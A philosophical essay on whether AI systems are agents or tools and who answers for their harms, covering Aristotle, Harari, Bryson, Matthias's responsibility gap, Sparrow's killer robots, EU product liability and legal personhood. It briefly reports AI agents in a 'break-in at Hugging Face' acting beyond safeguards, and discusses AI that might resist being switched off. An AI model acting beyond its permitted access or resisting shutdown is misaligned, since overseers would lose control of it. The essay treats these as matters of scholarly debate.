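In the fourth century BC, Aristotle counted agents among tools. He wrote in *Politics* that for the pilot of a ship, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man a living one. He called the slave a living possession and an instrument that ranks above all others. He then imagined instruments that did their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the legendary statues of Daedalus and the tripods of Hephaestus, which moved on their own. If shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, he argued, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

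People often quote this as an early forecast of automation, but it also shows that Aristotle thought a shuttle that wove by itself would still be a shuttle. To him, a thing could even anticipate what its owner wants, as Harari's second coffee machine does, and still be an instrument.

Enslaved people deliberated and made plans like anyone else, which is part of why enslaving them was such a serious wrong. Their owners used them as tools, but this did not make them any less agents. Aristotle was wrong to deny that slaves were full agents. He thought that a natural slave could follow reasoning but had no reason of his own.

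A guide dog is a less grim example of an agent used as a tool. The handler decides where to go and when to cross the road, and the dog works out how to get round a parked bicycle. Trainers also teach the dog to disobey unsafe orders, so if the handler says "forward" when a car is coming, a good guide dog stays where it is. The handler is still using the dog to get to the shops, even when it disobeys.

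The philosopher John Sullins draws a different conclusion from the guide dog. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he thinks the dog itself deserves praise, and argues that sufficiently autonomous robots should likewise no longer be called tools and should bear some moral responsibility. The dog may deserve praise, but that doesn't change who is using it or for what.

The word "tool" sounds worse when applied to an employee. A firm that hires an accountant does use her for its own ends, but she has agreed to the work, gets paid for it and can resign. Kant held that nobody should treat a person *merely* as a means. Taxi passengers use the driver as a means without wronging him, as long as they don't behave as if he had no purposes of his own. Calling the accountant a tool is insulting because it suggests that she has none.

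These cases make sense if "agent" names a capacity and "tool" names a relation:

- x is an agent
- x is a tool of person p for end e

Whether a thing is an agent depends on what it can do, but whether it is a tool depends on who is using it. The same recommendation algorithm can be Facebook's tool for raising engagement without being a tool of the user who meant to log off earlier. A thing can also stop being a tool without changing. For example, a guide dog that gets lost in a wood is nobody's tool until someone finds it.

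On this reading, Harari cannot use AI's agency to show that it is not a tool, and his critics cannot use its being a tool to show that it is not an agent. If he defines a tool as something that makes no decisions, then guide dogs are not tools either, and saying that AI isn't one loses most of its force as a warning. His real fear seems to be that people will lose control of AI, so that they no longer use it or it even uses them. An agent is more able to cause this than a knife is, so AI's agency is a reason to worry about losing control, but it doesn't show that people have already lost it.

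### The case that AI is a tool

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, replied to Harari after he repeated his claim on The Daily Show. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) distinguishes between presenting AI as people's competitor, their collaborator and their tool. She places Harari among those who see AI as a competitor. She also rejects calling AI a collaborator, because this treats an algorithm as if it had the same standing as a person. She thinks people should use AI for their own goals and keep it firmly under their control.

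Margaryan holds that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and that machines currently can't. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the same four properties to describe human agency. For Bandura, forethought is guiding one's behaviour by the results one expects, and intentionality is forming a plan and committing to it. Self-reactiveness is checking one's actions against a standard and correcting them. Self-reflexivity is the ability to examine one's own thoughts, abilities and values.

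Margaryan states that machines lack these features but doesn't argue for it in detail. An AI agent that plans a repair to a program, predicts its effects and tests the result seems to have at least a rough version of every feature except self-reflexivity. She could answer that a written plan isn't an intention unless something means it, but then she needs a premise like Searle's about consciousness. Self-reflexivity distinguishes people from machines better, but it also excludes cats and babies, so it is a condition for human agency and not for agency in general.

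Her strongest point, which doesn't depend on the list, comes from the philosopher Thomas Fuchs. He observes that when people seem to lose agency to machines, the agency really passes to whoever designs and controls the machines. If software sets a warehouse worker's shifts, the worker has less control than before, but his employer has more. Describing this as a contest between humans and AI leaves out the employer's role.

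In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has written about AI ethics since 1998, argues that people fully own robots and determine their goals, either directly or by specifying how the robots acquire their intelligence. She concludes that robots should have no legal or moral responsibility for what they do. Bryson wants people to stop treating robots as persons. Despite the paper's title, this is close to the opposite of slavery in Aristotle's time, which treated persons as instruments. She thinks that humanising robots dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility.

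Freedom to Tinker's *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats* defines an agent as anything that changes its environment, as a chemical agent does, and a moral agent as something that society holds responsible for the changes it makes. It accepts that robots are agents, but argues that society shouldn't transfer responsibility to them because people create their capacities and motivations. It is hard to accept that people fully create those of a neural network, whose weights come from training. People may still create them indirectly, but a company may then have indirectly created behaviour it never wanted and could not foresee.

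The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base the tool view on how technologies spread. Their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology" describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and compares it to electricity. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They argue that a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from any effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. In their view, many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI even without getting its aims right, and that controlling it doesn't look especially hard.

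The break-in at Hugging Face counts against part of this, since the harm came during development, and most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a live test with a way onto the internet is a kind of deployment, and that the missing safeguards were outside the model. That would preserve the principle, but it would also mean that keeping control starts well before a product goes on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

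### Describing AI and deciding how to treat it

The tool view combines the descriptive claim that AI systems lack agency with the practical claim that people should treat them as tools, by keeping control of them and answering for what they do. Margaryan defends both claims, while Bryson mainly defends the practical one. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues that nobody can simply discover whether AI should be a moral agent or a moral patient, because societies construct both their machines and their ethics. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction.

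Even if AI lacks agency, that gives little support to the claim that people should treat it as a tool. The argument works only if people may treat anything without agency as a tool. A river has no agency, but in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, largely because of what it means to the Māori people who live along it. Whether a system has interests that count morally is more relevant to how people should treat it than whether it acts.

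Inferring that AI is a tool from the claim that it ought to be one is a worse mistake. Good reasons for controlling something are not evidence that it lacks agency, and may even suggest that it has some. Armies put soldiers under command because soldiers can decide to do something else. The mistake could also be dangerous, because agents and passive objects need different precautions. Putting a knife on a high shelf is enough to keep it from doing harm, whereas a prisoner will look for a way out of a locked cell. Someone who infers that AI is passive because it ought to be a tool will take only the precautions that a passive object needs.

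Bryson offers a way to connect the claims. People decide what to build, so they could choose not to build machines that would have moral claims on them, and she thinks they have a duty to make that choice. A similar policy could keep agency out of future machines. This would be a reason to make the descriptive claim true, but not evidence that it is true of the systems companies have already built.

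### Who benefits from calling AI an agent

Timaite and Castelle, who see agency as something people assign to one another, analysed influential definitions of software agents from the 1990s. Nearly all included what the researchers call flexibility, the capacity to control and plan one's behaviour. Almost none included accountability, which they break down into others' praise or blame, the right to act in a certain way, and duties. They argue that agency makes no sense without accountability, and they fear what they call "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by blaming its AI agent.

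In 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, who was booking travel after his grandmother's death, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's rules did not allow that, and it refused to pay. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. In February 2024, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

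Timaite and Castelle would prefer regulators to license AI agents for particular kinds of work and to decide in advance who is accountable. They point out that California has already granted and revoked permission for driverless cars. In October 2023, a taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information and suspended its permits, without having to decide whether the car was an agent.

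They also suggest asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame the agent for a failure, when blame would teach it nothing, and whether they would give it a present and expect one back. If this sounds absurd, they argue, the system isn't an agent in the full social sense. These questions are a reasonable test for membership of a human community, although a guide dog would fail the one about presents.

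The word "tool" can also shift blame. If a murderer uses a kitchen knife, nobody sues the company that made it. A company that calls its AI agent a mere tool may be preparing to say that the customer misused it. Whichever word a company chooses, it helps to ask who would then have to pay for any harm.

### The responsibility gap

These arguments assume that some person or company deserves the blame. The programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias doubted this in 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn in use create cases where nobody does:

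1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They don't have enough control over a machine if they can't predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't, even in principle, predict what it will do.
4. Therefore they are not responsible for what it does.

If the machine isn't responsible either, nobody is. Matthias thought society had to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

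He supported the premise about control with the example of ordinary machines. People hold an operator responsible for the results when a machine works as its manual describes, but not when its brakes suddenly fail, because the operator has then lost control. He argued that the maker of a learning machine is in a similar position to the operator whose brakes failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his thesis as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

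The machine is a poor candidate to bear responsibility in their place. Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, lists conditions philosophers have set for responsibility, including some knowledge of the consequences of one's actions, the power to change events, and the capacity to fear sanctions or hope for rewards. An AI agent may have some of the knowledge and power. But punishing something that cannot fear sanctions seems pointless, except as a signal to others.

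The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked who had committed the war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could choose wrongly, and the more it learns, the less its choices are theirs. The commander's order to deploy it did not determine whom it attacked. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow added that armies may fight only if someone can justly answer for the deaths they cause, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control fully but are too young to bear responsibility.

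Sparrow therefore took up, at least for weapons, the option that Matthias had dismissed as unrealistic. His argument works only for machines that choose in a fairly strong sense. A mine or a Harpy has no reasons of its own, so responsibility stays with the people who laid or launched it.

### Replies to the gap

The most direct reply is that deploying something unpredictable is itself a choice. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but people blame him because he had control when he started drinking. A maker who can't predict exactly what a machine will do can also often predict what kind of thing might go wrong. The owner of a bad-tempered dog doesn't know whom it will bite or when, but is still at fault for leaving the gate open. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* similarly concludes that designers keep a strong moral responsibility even for agents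 that learn and can completely rewrite the tables controlling them.

This reply covers reckless and careless decisions, but some risks are worth taking. Suppose that human drivers kill 30 people a year in some city, that driverless cars would kill 10, and that the company has tested the cars as well as anyone could. Introducing them would be right, but ten people a year would still die because of something a car did, and nobody would be to blame. That isn't necessarily a gap in responsibility, because nobody is to blame either when a properly tested vaccine harms one patient in a million, and many countries simply compensate the patient.

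A rule can assign the duty to pay for harm, but it can't assign guilt. An employer usually has to compensate people whom an employee injures at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Timaite and Castelle mention legal scholars who want to apply this kind of liability to AI agents, which have no money of their own. Responsibility can also be shared. If an AI system gives a patient the wrong dose, the developer may have skipped a test, the hospital may have ignored a warning and the nurse may have stopped checking. It can be hard to say how much each contributed, but that doesn't mean none of them did.

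Sparrow would object to a rule that makes the commander answer for everything, because he thought it unfair to punish someone for actions they did not control. One could reply that an officer who accepts a command also accepts its risks, as a ship's captain does. This reply seems right for dismissal or loss of rank but is much less convincing for a long prison sentence, because criminal punishment normally requires that the person knew, or should have known, what would happen.

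Roman law already dealt with this problem for slaves and animals, since both could act in ways their owners had not chosen. When a slave damaged someone's property, the owner had to either pay for the damage or hand the slave over to the victim. The rule was cruel, but it made clear that the owner was responsible. In modern English law, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for the injuries it causes, however carefully they confined it.

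AI differs from tigers in ways that affect the argument. A faulty model can make the same mistake in a million places at once, whereas each tiger has its own temperament. But an AI company can often change or withdraw its product after selling it, which a breeder can't do with a dog. Matthias's premises leave out this kind of control, which doesn't depend on prediction. Matthias later emphasized power more than prediction. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

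### What the European Union's product liability law does

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if nobody proves they were careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas the 1985 directive it replaces was unclear about software.

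A household robot that learns from the family using it might leave the factory moving slowly, then learn that people thank it when tea arrives quickly. After three months, it might carry the kettle at a speed that nobody at the company tested and scald a visitor. Under the 1985 directive, the company could have argued that the defect didn't exist when it sold the robot.

The new directive makes that defence much harder. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The unpredictability that excuses the maker for Matthias is therefore part of the case against the maker under the directive. A company also can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if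 the cause was software still under its control, and control includes being able to send the product updates.

The visitor still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. That could be almost impossible with a neural network, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the visitor has shown to be likely, and the company then has to disprove it.

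The directive leaves some of the gap open. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss, so someone whose savings an AI agent spends on worthless shares will need a different law. Only individuals can claim, so a company can't use the directive if an AI agent breaks into its servers. Unless national law excludes this defence, a manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company might try this defence for behaviour that no test could have revealed, but the likely reply is that everyone already knew the product could develop unexpected behaviour.

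In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to sue people and companies for negligence involving AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The remaining rules treat the robot as a product, so courts don't have to decide whether it is an agent, and calling it one would not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

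### Legal personhood

Some people have proposed closing the responsibility gap by making the machine itself liable. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, for example by owning property, making contracts or being a party in court. Companies are legal persons, so the status doesn't require consciousness. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, meant to avoid the question of whether they have minds.

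In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could make good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year. In October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

Several American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024 with a law that also excludes plants, bodies of water and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from owning property, running companies or getting married. Like the rulings on AI inventors, these measures settle only who can hold rights.

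The main practical objection to making an AI system a legal person is that the machine has no money. A company could hand its riskiest work to an AI person with a thousand euros in its account, and let that person go bankrupt if something went wrong. Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warned in 2017 that people could use AI persons as a shield against liability. Supporters can answer that the law could require each AI person to hold enough capital or insurance, but the law already requires insurance for cars without treating cars as legal persons.

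In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems a few rights to make people safer. They argue that a capable system with its own goals might resist people who can switch it off whenever they like. If it could own property and make enforceable contracts, it would have something to lose from conflict and something to gain from trade. This argument depends on AI systems being agents that respond to incentives, so it doesn't apply to a pre-programmed machine such as a coffee machine. A system that owns property also has more means of acting without anyone's permission, and Salib and Goldstein have to weigh that drawback against the benefit.

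Timaite and Castelle agree with legal scholars who think that full personhood for AI is unlikely in the near future. They add that an AI agent could still be part of a system of accountability without being a person. A guide dog, for example, is not a legal person in most countries, and if it trips someone in a shop, the dog is not the one held liable.
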